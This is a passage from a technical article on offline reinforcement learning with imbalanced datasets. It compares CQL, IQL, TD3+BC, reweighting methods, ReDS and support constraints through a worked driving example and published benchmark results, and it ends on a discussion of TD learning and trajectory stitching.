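The second part pulls each value towards the correct one. The first part is smallest when $e^{Q(a)}$ is proportional to $\beta(a)$, which ranks the actions purely by how often they occur. Differentiating the whole expression and setting the result to zero gives

$$Q(a)=y(a)-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{e^{Q(a)}/\sum_b e^{Q(b)}}{\beta(a)}-1\right).$$

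The correction divides by $\beta(a)$, so it falls most heavily on rare actions. With two actions, a better one that makes up a share $p$ of the data (less than half) and is worth $\Delta Q$ more, the learned values have the right order only if

$$\alpha<\frac{4\,\Delta Q\,p\,(1-p)}{1-2p}.$$

In the town with the ring road, $p$ is 0.05 and $\Delta Q$ is 0.30, so the limit is 0.063. If the side street were ten times rarer, the limit would be about ten times lower. The limit for a KL penalty falls more slowly, only with the logarithm of the rarity. This calculation covers one junction without a neural network, so it shows how CQL can go wrong but doesn't predict its scores.

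TD3+BC's squared penalty causes a different problem by pulling the policy towards the average recorded action. Suppose a steering value of 0 takes the ring road, 1 takes the side street, and the learned value rises linearly between them. The best steering under the penalty is then $p+\Delta Q/(2\alpha)$, up to a maximum of 1, where $p$ is the fraction of recorded drives that took the side street, $\Delta Q$ is how much higher the learned value is for the side street, and $\alpha$ is the penalty's weight. With $\alpha=1$ this comes to 0.20, a direction that no recorded drive took and that probably leads into a building.

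Hong and colleagues found that weakening the penalty often worked less well than changing which data it applies to, since a weaker penalty also gives the policy more freedom to pick unseen actions with inflated values.

They also compared reweighting only the penalty with reweighting the whole training objective. On segmented Hopper data with 10% expert trajectories, CQL scored 5.4 without reweighting, 57.1 with the penalty reweighted and 64.9 with everything reweighted. The corresponding Walker2d scores were 1.7, 1.4 and 8.2. The penalty therefore looks like the main cause of the failure on Hopper, but something else must be wrong on Walker2d. For the penalty-only version, however, the paper describes removing the weights from the policy update and an entropy setting but not from the TD error, so some of the improvement on Hopper could have come from learning better values.

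### What the imbalance measure captures

The imbalance measure $\mathbb{V}_+$, the positive-sided variance of returns, counts only returns above the mean. If nine of ten trajectories have a return of 0 and one has a return of 10, the mean is 1, the good trajectory lies 9 above it, and $\mathbb{V}_+=9^2/10=8.1$. If five of the ten were good, the mean would be 5 and $\mathbb{V}_+$ would rise to $5\times5^2/10=12.5$. With one good trajectory in a hundred, $\mathbb{V}_+$ would fall to 0.98.

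By this measure, a 50% mixture is the most imbalanced of the four and a 1% mixture the least. But the algorithms generally did best on the 50% mixtures, so a low value does not mean that a dataset is easy.

### Three ways to change the data

The simplest remedy is top-percentage filtering, which selects trajectories as top-percentage cloning does but trains a value-based algorithm on them. The percentage is again hard to choose. Hong and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 50%, so when only 1% of trajectories were good, at least nine-tenths of those kept were random. On the mixtures with 1% expert data, CQL averaged 8.3 with filtering and 13.2 with ordinary uniform sampling.

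*Advantage weighting* replaces the cut-off with a gradual preference. It samples each step of trajectory $\tau$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{G(\tau)-V_0(s_0)}{\eta}\right),$$

where $V_0(s_0)$ is the average return expected from the trajectory's starting state and $\eta$ sets how strong the preference is. In the town, every driver starts from the same estate, so $V_0$ makes no difference. With $\eta=0.1$, a side-street trip gets about $e^3\approx20$ times the weight of a ring-road trip. The side street then makes up about half of the choices sampled at the junction, instead of 5%, and a penalty towards the data no longer favours the ring road. On the mixtures with 1% expert data, CQL's average rose to 57.5.

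*Density-ratio weighting* gives each step its own weight,

$$w(s,a)=\frac{\mathcal{D}_w(s,a)}{\mathcal{D}(s,a)},$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the recorded distribution of steps and $\mathcal{D}_w$ is the distribution that a better policy would have produced. The program doesn't know $\mathcal{D}_w$, so it looks for weights that maximise the weighted reward, $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[w(s,a)\,r(s,a)]$. Without any restriction, it would put all the weight on the steps that earn the most. In the town, that would be the last step into the office, which doesn't help a driver at the first junction.

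A *flow constraint* rules this out:

$$\mathcal{D}_w(s')=\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathcal{D}_w(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s'.$$

The weighted traffic leaving a state must equal the weighted traffic arriving there. To put weight on the last step into the office, the program must also put weight on steps that lead there, all the way back along some route. This form of the constraint has no discount, so the method doesn't need to estimate where trajectories start.

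The program can't check the constraint everywhere, so it penalises violations in the recorded steps and trains a network to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[w(s,a)\,r(s,a)-\lambda_F\big(w(s')-w(s,a)\big)^2\Big]-\lambda_K\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{D}_w\,\|\,\mathcal{D}).$$

The squared term is only an approximation. Suppose the ring road and the side street join just before the office. The ideal weights are 20 on the side street, 0 on the ring road and 1 after the junction, because all trips pass through that last stretch. The flow balances, but the drop from 20 to 1 still raises the penalty as if it were a violation.

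The last term discourages large weights on a few rare steps, which reduces overfitting but pulls the weighted data back towards the original frequencies. On one segmented Hopper dataset with 10% medium trajectories, raising $\lambda_K$ from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced CQL's score from 55.4 to 3.6. IQL tolerated the stronger setting, so the best value depends on the algorithm.

### Results with similar and diverse starts

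The table below gives the published scores, averaged over the four robots, for mixtures with 10% expert data. In the last column, the program began learning density ratios from data sampled with advantage weights.

| Starting states | Algorithm | Uniform | Top percentage | Advantage | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | CQL | 24.5 | 66.6 | 102.6 | 105.5 |
| Similar | IQL | 50.5 | 59.2 | 109.5 | 108.1 |
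| Similar | TD3+BC | 31.2 | 45.5 | 90.5 | 88.9 |
| Diverse | CQL | 13.7 | 38.2 | 45.1 | 48.0 |
| Diverse | IQL | 30.3 | 22.0 | 67.7 | 72.5 |
| Diverse | TD3+BC | 22.2 | 23.1 | 42.8 | 49.6 |

When trajectories start in similar states, advantage weighting solves most of the problem, and density ratios add little. The good trajectories contained enough information for near-expert performance, so missing data can't explain the lower scores from uniform sampling. Dataset size still matters, though. IQL with advantage weighting scored 126.0 on Ant with the full dataset but 27.8 with the small one. With small datasets containing 1% or 5% good trajectories, no method did better than a random policy.

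All the scores fall when the starting points are diverse, partly because a high return no longer means good decisions. In the town example, a driver who starts two steps from the office earns 0.90 without making any clever choices, while one who finds the side street earns 0.66. Top-percentage filtering would keep the first trip and might discard the second. The segments also differ in length, so a long, mediocre segment can earn more than a short, excellent one.

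Advantage weighting is meant to correct for this by subtracting the return expected from each starting state, but it has to estimate that expected return from the same recorded returns. If only one trip starts from a particular place, the best-fitting estimate is that trip's own return, so its advantage is zero however well or badly the driver did. Hong and colleagues likewise blame inaccurate estimates from short trajectories.

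Density ratios don't depend on a trajectory's total return. Hong and colleagues recorded 1,000 trajectories in a small grid of four rooms, none of them optimal. Unlike filtering and advantage weighting, density-ratio weighting could select good steps from different trajectories, so it closely reproduced how often an optimal policy would visit each part of the grid.

The average gains in the table are modest, though, and results vary widely between robots. With diverse starts and 5% expert data, CQL scored 102.0 on Ant with density ratios and 29.1 with advantage weighting. On Walker2d, it scored 0.7 with density ratios and 85.3 with top-percentage filtering. Each score comes from three random seeds, so small differences mean little, but the gap on Walker2d is large enough to show that no one weighting is always best.

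Reweighting can also hurt performance when the task requires stitching together parts of different trajectories. On the large "play" AntMaze dataset, IQL scored 43.3 with uniform sampling, 9.3 with advantage weighting and 10.0 with density ratios that started from advantage weights. Filtering scored 0 on all four medium and large maze datasets. This is probably because these methods discard or downweight trajectories that don't reach the goal but contain useful parts of a route.

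### Can implicit Q-learning surpass its data?

On the small datasets, IQL with reweighting performed worse than CQL. Hong and colleagues suggest that IQL may mainly copy good trajectories rather than improve on them, because it lacks CQL's "explicit dynamic programming". However, IQL does use dynamic programming, since it bootstraps from values weighted towards the best recorded actions.

The paper's own maze results also count against the suggestion. With uniform sampling, IQL's scores on the four medium and large AntMaze datasets add up to 228.0, while CQL's add up to 2.8. A method that could only replicate whole trajectories would struggle on those tasks. (CQL's near-zero scores may partly reflect its settings, since it has done much better on medium-sized mazes elsewhere.)

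IQL derives its policy by cloning recorded actions with different weights. It can surpass the recorded trajectories by combining them, but it has little ability to choose an action better than any in the data. CQL's policy can look for such actions, which may help when good examples are scarce.

### Rare states

The datasets so far mixed common bad actions with rare good ones. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) studies data in which whole regions of the environment are rarely visited. It ranks states by how often they appear in the data and assumes a *power law*, in which the state at rank $x$ has probability proportional to $1/x^{\eta}$. With 100 states and $\eta=1$, the most common state accounts for 19% of visits and the least common for 0.19%. With $\eta=2$, these become 61% and 0.006%.

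In their datasets, the common states contain a mixture of good and bad behaviour, while the data for rare states comes mostly from experts. A robot that seldom gets out of the first of several rooms produces data like this, because only its best attempts reach the last one. To illustrate the problem, they generated trajectories through four connected rooms with a controller whose chance of taking the correct action rose from 10% to 100%.

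When CQL was trained on these data with a penalty strength of $\alpha=5$, the policy could depart from the poor behaviour in the first room and get out, but it failed in the last room, where it had too few examples to estimate values well. At $\alpha=20$, it followed the good examples in the last room but copied the bad ones in the first. Neither setting worked for the whole route, because the policy needed to depart from the majority behaviour in the first room and copy it in the last.

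Uniform sampling may be a second cause, because the network rarely trains on rare states. In an AntMaze experiment, Jiang and colleagues found larger TD errors near the rarely reached goal than near the start. They tried *prioritised experience replay*, which draws steps with large TD errors more often, but CQL's performance fell. They think the prioritisation changed the effective behaviour policy during training and made the values less accurate. Unlike advantage weighting, this method favours steps that are hard to predict, whether or not they are good.

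Their own remedy was to retrieve, for every state, the ten most similar states from a larger auxiliary dataset, average them and add the result to the network's input. As the medium-sized maze data became more imbalanced, CQL's success fell from about 60 to 20, while the retrieval version's fell less. The retrieval version also had the best final score on 10 of 12 tasks. It had an advantage, however, because ordinary CQL had no access to the auxiliary data. Every method failed on the most imbalanced maze data.

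### Rebalancing without looking at returns

In an earlier paper, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) treated skewed data much like a classification dataset with rare categories. They showed that CQL's scores on HalfCheetah and Walker2d fell as the share of random data rose from 50% to 90%. To address this, they grouped the recorded steps into clusters by state, action and reward, and sampled each step with a probability proportional to $1/n^{\eta}$, where $n$ is the size of its cluster.

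On HalfCheetah data with 10% expert steps, two clusters separated expert steps from random ones almost perfectly. The smaller cluster contained 95,346 expert steps and no random ones, while the larger contained 899,100 random steps and 4,553 expert ones. With $\eta=1$, each sampled step is equally likely to come from either cluster, so the expert share of the samples rises from 10% to about 50%.

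This works because the rare steps in these mixtures are also the good ones. If a log held 900,000 competent steps and 100,000 from crashes, the same rule would draw half its samples from the crashes. Because the values of rare steps are uncertain, Zhang and colleagues also made CQL's penalty stricter near them. As random data increased, the full method's performance declined much more slowly than CQL's on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but differed little from CQL's on Hopper. The full method also loosened CQL's general pessimism, so we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from rebalancing.

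### Reachable goals, expert memories and learned rewards

For robots that must reach many different goals, the balance of the data also depends on which goals the program pairs with each recorded step. Sampling goals at random from the whole dataset helps with stitching, but in many of the pairs the robot can't reach the goal or is moving the wrong way. In *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, Yang and Pajarinen (2025) train a classifier to recognise goals that the robot can probably reach. Its positive examples are goals reached later in the same trajectory, and its unlabelled examples are random goals. The classifier's only input is the learned Q-value, and its score $C$ sets a sampling weight proportional to $e^C$.

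Since $C$ lies between 0 and 1, the program favours one goal over another by a factor of at most 2.7. Even so, the effect on TD3+BC was large in two robot-arm tasks, pushing an object and picking it up:

| Expert share | Push, uniform | Push, weighted | Pick up, uniform | Pick up, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28.2 | 34.2 | 28.2 | 31.6 |
| 30% | 11.8 | 30.1 | 16.7 | 26.2 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 28.3 | 3.6 | 23.8 |

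On these two tasks, the benefit of weighting grows as expert data become scarcer, although Yang and Pajarinen conclude that it diminishes. Their conclusion fits some of the harder tasks better. When a robotic hand had to rotate a block around one axis, weighting raised the score from 32.8 to 49.4 with 50% expert data and made no difference with 10%.

A third algorithm in the study, MCQ, is a milder form of conservative Q-learning that doesn't add a cloning penalty to the policy. On the pushing task with 10% expert data, it scored 31.8 without weighting and 33.1 with it. Weighting produced larger gains for TD3+BC, whose cloning penalty keeps the policy close to the bad actions in the data. This supports the idea that behaviour regularisation causes majority-following, but only indirectly, because MCQ and TD3+BC differ in other ways too.

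Yang and Pajarinen want reachability weighting to make a goal 2 steps away and one 10 steps away equally likely in training, as long as the robot can reach both, so the method is not designed to find short routes.

Another approach stores the good trajectories separately, so the majority can't outweigh them. In *Re:Frame*, Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2025) gave a decision transformer a memory of 60 expert trajectories. (They call this 0.1% of a 6,000-trajectory dataset, but it is 1%.) At each step, the model looks up the most similar stored moment and uses the expert's action there to adjust its own. The memory improved the score in three of four settings, including from 67.6 to 78.3 on medium Hopper data. Fine-tuning the transformer on the same 60 trajectories reached only 68.3, so the improvement depended on how the model used the examples as well as on having them.

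In the fourth setting, Hopper data from a policy's whole training history, the memory reduced the score from 82.7 to 69.7. Cutting the memory to 30 trajectories reduced the score further, to 3.0, although the same cut made almost no difference on medium Walker2d data. Retrieval needs enough examples to cover the situations the robot will meet. Someone must also identify the expert trajectories in advance, which the weighting methods don't require.

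Most of those weighting methods need rewards, which real robot recordings often lack. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate progress from video, using more than a million trajectories that included failures. It's hard to say how far along a failed attempt is at each moment, so the model also learned to judge which of two attempts was better. On unfamiliar scenes, these comparisons raised the agreement between the model's ranking of attempts and the true ranking from 0.31 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect. Adding failed attempts to the comparisons raised it to 0.64.

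Liang and colleagues then used these estimates as rewards for IQL, which learned two tasks on a real robot arm from a mixture of expert and noisy demonstrations. The average success rate was 2.4 times that of the best alternative reward on each task. Each comparison used the same algorithm and demonstrations, so the improvement came from the rewards. A learner needs rewards that distinguish good behaviour from bad, though even correct values aren't always enough to overcome a skewed dataset.

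## Mazes where the data are narrow in some places and varied in others

In Jiang and colleagues' four-room maze, no single strength of CQL's penalty worked for the whole route, partly because the last room had few examples. *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem that can arise even when the data cover every place equally. For example, nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but when merging onto a motorway, some are quick and safe while many hesitate or merge dangerously. A policy should copy the log closely at the light but be free to depart from the majority when merging. Singh and colleagues call such data *heteroskedastic*, the statistical term for data whose spread varies.

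### What each constraint permits

A *distributional constraint* limits how far the policy's action probabilities can move from the behaviour policy's:

$$D(\pi,\beta)(s)\le\varepsilon .$$

$D$ can be the KL divergence, for example. Most programs use $\alpha D$ as a penalty instead of setting a hard limit. The divergence that CQL's penalty implies is

$$D(\pi,\beta)(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

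A support constraint only rules actions out. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, write it as

$$\beta(a\mid s)\le\varepsilon\;\Longrightarrow\;\pi(a\mid s)=0 .$$

At the town's first junction, with its 95/5 split, the constraints compare as follows.

| Policy at the junction | KL divergence | CQL's divergence | Support constraint, threshold 1% |
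|---|---|---|---|
| Always the ring road | 0.05 | 0.05 | allowed |
| Half and half | 0.83 | 4.3 | allowed |
| Always the side street | 3.0 | 19 | allowed |
| Sometimes the unexplored alley | infinite | infinite | forbidden |

A KL limit of 0.1 lets the policy take the side street at most 17% of the time, however much shorter that route is. The support constraint sets no such cap on routes whose frequency in the data is above its threshold, but a threshold of 10% would rule out both the side street and the alley.

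Permitting a rare action does not make it safe. Kumar and colleagues bound the learner's error using how far the permitted policies can stray from the data and how much performance is lost, compared with the best policy overall, by restricting the choice of policies. Lowering the threshold reduces that loss but lets policies stray further, into places with few recorded steps.

### Why one strength cannot suit every state

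The infinite penalty for the alley assumes the program has the exact value of $\beta$. A neural network trained to imitate the drivers gives some probability to actions nobody took. Suppose the town also has a bridge that everyone drives straight across. The network gives swerving a probability of 0.001, and the value estimate wrongly rates swerving 0.30 higher than going straight, the same advantage the side street really has at the junction.

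With a KL penalty, the policy is proportional to $\beta e^{Q/\alpha}$. It takes the side street 90% of the time when $\alpha$ is about 0.058, but it then swerves on 15% of its bridge crossings. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.13 cuts the swerving to 1%, but the policy then takes the side street only 35% of the time. A support constraint with a threshold of 1% allows the side street, which has probability 0.05 under $\beta$, and rules out the swerve, which has probability 0.001.

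This conflict wouldn't arise if there were only one state. Singh and colleagues point out that a distributional constraint with a well-chosen strength should already work well in that case.

A maze on a grid of 24 by 16 squares illustrates the conflict. In the narrow hallways, the recorded behaviour always headed for the goal. In the wide rooms, it moved away from the exit 80% of the time. If the other four actions shared the rest equally, the correct one had about 5%. Neighbouring squares had similar numerical descriptions, so a network can easily generalise wrongly from one to the next.

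Singh and colleagues found that CQL and advantage-weighted regression, a form of weighted cloning, failed to reach the goal at any constraint strength they tried. With strong constraints the policies got stuck in the rooms, and with weak ones they hit the hallway walls. The method Singh and colleagues propose succeeded 80% of the time.

### Measuring how uneven the data are

Their measure of unevenness, *differential concentrability*, compares the policy's divergence from the data at pairs of states it visits:

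$$C^\pi_{\text{diff}}=\mathbb{E}_{s_1,s_2\sim d^\pi}\left[\left(\sqrt{\frac{D(\pi,\beta)(s_1)}{\mu(s_1)}}-\sqrt{\frac{D(\pi,\beta)(s_2)}{\mu(s_2)}}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $d^\pi$ is the distribution of states the policy visits and $\mu(s)$ is the share of the data at $s$. In a world with two equally common states, if the best action makes up 5% of the data in each state, a policy that always takes it has a divergence of 19 in both, and the measure is zero. If its share is 5% in one state and 100% in the other, the divergences are 19 and 0, and the measure is 19. So a policy can be far from the data in every state without the data counting as uneven.

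The main theorem links this measure to the choice of $\alpha$. Singh and colleagues argue that uneven data need a larger $\alpha$ to guarantee that the policy won't be much worse than the behaviour policy, but that a larger $\alpha$ also limits how much the policy can improve.

This limits what the method can guarantee, but a policy without a guarantee may still do well. The argument also seems to have a gap, because it assumes that the total penalty, $\alpha$ times the average divergence, keeps growing as $\alpha$ rises. At the town's junction, the total grows only until $\alpha$ reaches 0.0075 and then shrinks, because the policy moves back towards the data faster than $\alpha$ increases. The gridworld is better evidence of the conflict than the theorem.

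### How ReDS changes conservative Q-learning

Because CQL raises the values of recorded actions, the ring road gets most of the raising at the junction. The new method, *ReDS* (short for reweighting distribution constraints to support), counteracts this with an extra network, $\rho$, that learns which actions are common but poor. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Train $\rho$ to imitate recorded actions, weighting each by $\exp(-A(s,a)/T)$. The advantage $A$ is how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice, and $T$ is a temperature. The minus sign gives poor actions the most weight.
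2. Train the Q-network on the usual TD error plus $\alpha$ times the penalty $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Q]+\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[Q]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[Q]$.
3. Update the policy towards actions with high values.

With a table, one update of the values gives

$$Q(s,a)=y(s,a)-\alpha\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)+\rho(a\mid s)}{2\,\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right],$$

where $y$ is the TD target. Ordinary CQL has $\pi/\beta$ in place of the fraction. Singh and colleagues chose to reweight the actions that the penalty pushes down, since reweighting the ones it pushes up could turn errors in the estimate of $\beta$ into severe overestimation.

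The ReDS paper calls the result an approximate support constraint, but the correction still divides by $\beta$, so frequency still matters. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, the targets are correct and the side street is worth 0.30 more than the ring road. Under CQL, the two routes' corrected values are equal when the policy takes the side street 19% of the time. ReDS raises this share to 39% if $\rho$ always picks the ring road. Halving CQL's penalty would raise it to 34%, so most of the change comes from the factor of one half in front of $\pi$.

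Singh and colleagues acknowledge that ReDS acts like CQL at half strength in one case, when $T$ is very large and $\rho$ becomes an ordinary clone. A good test of ReDS should therefore include CQL with weaker penalties. The gridworld experiment does, and CQL failed with all of them.

### Results in the larger mazes

For a harder test, Singh and colleagues made four new datasets for AntMaze. They collected the data with the standard policy but disturbed its actions by an amount that depended on the robot's position. The disturbances are mostly random in the "noisy" datasets, while the "biased" ones add a strong, systematic push whose direction varies across the maze.

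They compared ReDS with CQL, IQL and two methods they class as support constraints, BEAR and EDAC. BEAR, by Kumar and colleagues, penalises the difference between the policy's actions and the recorded ones, estimated from samples. EDAC uses a large set of varied Q-networks. The unevenness column shows how much the divergence between a CQL policy and the data varies across states, measured as a standard deviation. This is a simpler stand-in for differential concentrability.

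| Dataset | Unevenness | BEAR | EDAC | IQL | CQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, noisy | 18 | 0 | 0 | 44 | 55 | 73 |
| Large, noisy | 18 | 0 | 0 | 39 | 42 | 53 |
| Medium, biased | 9 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 73 | 74 |
| Large, biased | 9 | 0 | 0 | 41 | 50 | 45 |

ReDS clearly leads on the noisy data. On the biased data, it matches CQL in the medium maze and trails it in the large one. The biased data are closer to a skewed dataset, because a systematic push can make the wrong direction the usual one, while random noise leaves the average action nearly right. The maze results therefore give little evidence that ReDS can recover a rare good action when most actions in the data are bad.

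The scores are averages over three random seeds. For every method, Singh and colleagues picked the best checkpoint by testing checkpoints in the maze, which an offline learner couldn't do. They also tried four values of $T$ for ReDS and kept CQL's other settings unchanged.

BEAR and EDAC scored zero in every maze, even after some tuning of both, so a method's label is a poor guide to whether it will work. The mazes also had long routes and a reward only at the goal, which made them harder.

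### Robot arms, Atari games and standard data

The robot-arm tasks give better evidence about skewed choices. A program had to control an arm from camera images, using data from scripted policies that grasped objects fairly reliably but had an 85% bias towards putting them in the wrong place. On a pick-and-place task, CQL succeeded 6.5% of the time and ReDS 15.1%, compared with 4% for the behaviour policy. On a hard bin-sorting task, CQL succeeded 6.1% of the time and ReDS 23.1%. On an easier version, where the data were much less uneven, CQL reached 31.2% and ReDS 31.4%.

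Singh and colleagues also mixed recordings from different stages of an Atari player's training. The openings of the games came from later, more skilled stages and the endings from earlier, more random ones. Over ten games, ReDS outscored CQL in aggregate with mixtures of two and of five policies, and at both penalty strengths they tested, 0.1 and 0.2. They don't report CQL at 0.05, so it's unclear whether a weaker penalty could account for the gain at 0.1.

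They expected ReDS to make no difference on standard D4RL datasets and concluded that it neither helped nor hurt. But in their results for six locomotion datasets, ReDS scored modestly higher than CQL, with a total of 550.3 against 523.5, and was ahead on five of the six. They measured an unevenness of only 2 for two D4RL maze datasets but give no figures for the locomotion datasets. If the locomotion data really are even, part of ReDS's advantage must come from something else, and the halved penalty is an obvious candidate. The conference version, *ReDS* (2023), makes the same general argument about uneven data.

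### Why earlier support constraints gave little benefit

Kumar and colleagues argued in 2019 that requiring a policy to match the action frequencies in the data is too restrictive. If the behaviour policy is nearly random, for example, a policy that has to resemble it will also be nearly random, even when the data are good enough to learn a better one.

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this benefit on four simulated robots and didn't find it. KL and Wasserstein penalties, which don't target support, did about as well as BEAR's penalty. They also briefly tried two divergences designed for support matching and saw no clear gain. They suggested that noise in the recorded behaviour adds more variety to the states than to the actions taken in any one state, and that targeting support might matter more in smaller state spaces. Singh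 and colleagues argue instead that the result arose because standard datasets are too even to need a support constraint.

BEAR may also have been a poor test of the idea. Its measure, *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), compares samples of actions by their similarity. Calculated from the exact frequencies at the junction, the squared MMD would be 361 times as large for always taking the side street as for always taking the ring road, the same ratio as for CQL's divergence. BEAR estimates MMD from samples, which blurs this difference but doesn't make MMD a strict support constraint. Wu and colleagues found that, with the recommended limit, the policy almost never satisfied the constraint, so BEAR kept raising its penalty.

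MMD can also penalise unseen actions too little when the recorded actions form separate clusters, as they do in data mixing a medium policy with an expert. On such data, *BRAC+* (2021) found that an MMD penalty did no better than behavioural cloning for two simulated robots, while a KL penalty did much better.

Hong and colleagues later wrote that support constraints suit imbalanced data in theory but had not significantly improved on distributional constraints. They cite Singh and colleagues for this, although that paper reports gains for its own method. The remark is fairer as a description of the earlier methods.

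### Removing frequency from the constraint

More recent work still treats frequency as a problem. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a policy under a distributional constraint can beat the behaviour policy by at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and the constraint limits the KL divergence to $2\varepsilon$. This holds even when the data contain the best behaviour. The bound is loose, though. With a discount of 0.95 and a largest reward of 1, no policy can earn more than 20, and the bound says something new only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0006.

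A more direct approach divides the frequencies out. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes InAC, a method from 2023 that weights each recorded action by

$$\exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\alpha}-\log\beta(a\mid s)\right).$$

The second term cancels the action's frequency in the data, leaving a policy proportional to $e^{A/\alpha}$ over the supported actions. At the town's junction with $\alpha=0.1$, this policy takes the side street 95% of the time, compared with 51% under a KL penalty of the same strength. But the program has to estimate $\beta$, and if it estimates the side street's frequency as 1% instead of 5%, the side street's weight is five times too large.

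Repeated policy improvement can also gradually reduce the influence of the dataset's action frequencies. *PIQL* (2025) describes STR, a method that reweights the current policy instead of the original behaviour policy $\beta$, so each round starts where the last one ended. The update can never give probability to an action that $\beta$ excludes. If each round multiplies an action's probability by $e^{A/\alpha}$ with $\alpha=0.5$, and the values stay fixed, the side street's probability rises from 5% to 9% in the first round and passes 50% in the fifth.

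*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead maximises the total probability that the policy gives to supported actions. Any mix of the ring road and the side street meets this objective equally well. A diffusion model, a network that learns to generate realistic samples, is used to identify the supported actions. The paper reports significant gains on a range of offline benchmarks.

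By contrast, *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the usual kind of constraint but adjusts its strength automatically, so that it doesn't need tuning for every dataset. That helps when datasets differ, but a single strength for a whole dataset would still be a compromise between the strengths that suit the bridge and the junction.

Instead of modelling $\beta$, Mao and colleagues let the Q-learning target use any action within a certain distance of a recorded one, so the side street is permitted equally whether the data contain one trip down it or a thousand. The permitted distance is larger around poor actions, where there is more to gain from searching, and smaller around good ones. They report state-of-the-art results on the standard locomotion and AntMaze benchmarks, and strong results with noisy or limited data. The method needs a sensible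 distance. If steering angles between those for the ring road and the side street lead into a building, a large distance around the ring-road action would permit some of those angles.

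## A block-moving puzzle that tests whether TD learning is needed

Researchers usually credit TD learning with the ability to stitch, which means joining parts of different trajectories. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, by Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), tests this view with a puzzle in which an agent moves boxes around a small grid. In one version of the puzzle, only a TD method could stitch, and even that method failed with four boxes. In another version, most Monte Carlo methods stitched well too. The puzzle has no rare short route, so the results are about stitching and apply only indirectly to skewed data.

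### Trajectories that never meet

When values are stored in a table, TD learning passes a value from one trajectory to another only where both visit the same state, as the two groups of drivers did at the bakery. If the second group had started at a florist next door, the table would have separate entries for the bakery and the florist, and no value would pass between them.

Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, quantified how much such meetings matter when the number of states is finite. With large datasets, a coefficient measuring how much the trajectories pool completely determines the percentage by which TD learning reduces the squared error, which can be very large or close to zero. When comparing two actions, the error of direct estimates generally grows with the length of the task, but they show that TD's error is bounded by a shorter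 "trajectory crossing time". For example, if two roads soon merge, TD learning uses a single estimate for the shared stretch, and any error in it mostly cancels out of the comparison.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues argue that outside small tabular problems, trajectories almost never cross. They compare an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, which often crosses its own path, with a fly in an empty room, which seldom does. In the box puzzle, crossings quickly become less likely as boxes are added. On a grid of 36 squares, the agent and one box can be arranged in 1,296 ways, and the agent and four identical boxes in about 2.1 million. Two trajectories that each visited 100 of these states at random would share, on average, about eight states with one box and 0.005 with four.

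Any stitching then has to come from the network treating similar states, such as the bakery and the florist, alike. A Monte Carlo network does this too, so in principle it could also stitch.

However, it is odd that a Monte Carlo method can stitch. If no recorded driver went from the estate to the office, the exact Monte Carlo value of that trip is zero, and a network that fitted its data perfectly would predict that the office is unreachable. The network can stitch only if it wrongly gives the trip a value above zero. The revised version of the paper, *Is Temporal-Difference Learning the Only Path to Stitching in RL?*, suggests that this might happen because a model that joins the pieces may be simpler than one that keeps them apart.

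### Exact and generalised stitching

Bortkiewicz and colleagues sort tests by what the training data contain. Here, $s \to g$ means a trajectory from $s$ to $g$, and $w$ is a waypoint between them.

| Kind of test | In the training data | At test time |
|---|---|---|
| No stitching | Complete trajectories $s' \to g'$ | A new pair $s \to g$ of the same kind |
| Exact stitching | $s \to w$ and $w \to g$, but not $s \to g$ | $s \to g$ |
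| Generalised stitching | $s \to w'$ and $w'' \to g$, with no waypoint in common | $s \to g$ |

The bakery example is exact stitching, and with the florist it becomes generalised stitching. Tests also differ in whether solutions stay within the states that the training data cover. A test is *closed* if every solution can, and *open* if solutions are likely to leave those states.

Ghugare and colleagues had already shown why collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove the need to stitch. Suppose several policies $\beta_h$ produced the data, one for each kind of driver $h$, and let $\beta$ be a clone of the pooled log. The clone visits each place as often as the drivers did on average, but it can connect different places:

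$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_h\big[p^{\beta_h}(s)\,p^{\beta_h}(g\mid s)\big]}_{\text{pairs in the training data}} \;\ne\; \underbrace{p^{\beta}(s)\,p^{\beta}(g\mid s)}_{\text{pairs the clone can produce}}.$$

In the bakery example, the clone sometimes drives from the estate to the office, a trip that even an infinite log from the drivers would not contain. Park and colleagues call this kind of joining *goal stitching*, to distinguish it from the "regular" stitching that improves on suboptimal data.

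### Moving boxes between quarters

The first puzzle, called Quarters, tests exact stitching on a 6 by 6 grid. In training, the boxes start in one quarter of the grid and the agent must move them to a neighbouring quarter. At test time, it must move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. The agent could do this by making two of the moves it learned in training, one after the other, but no training task requires both.

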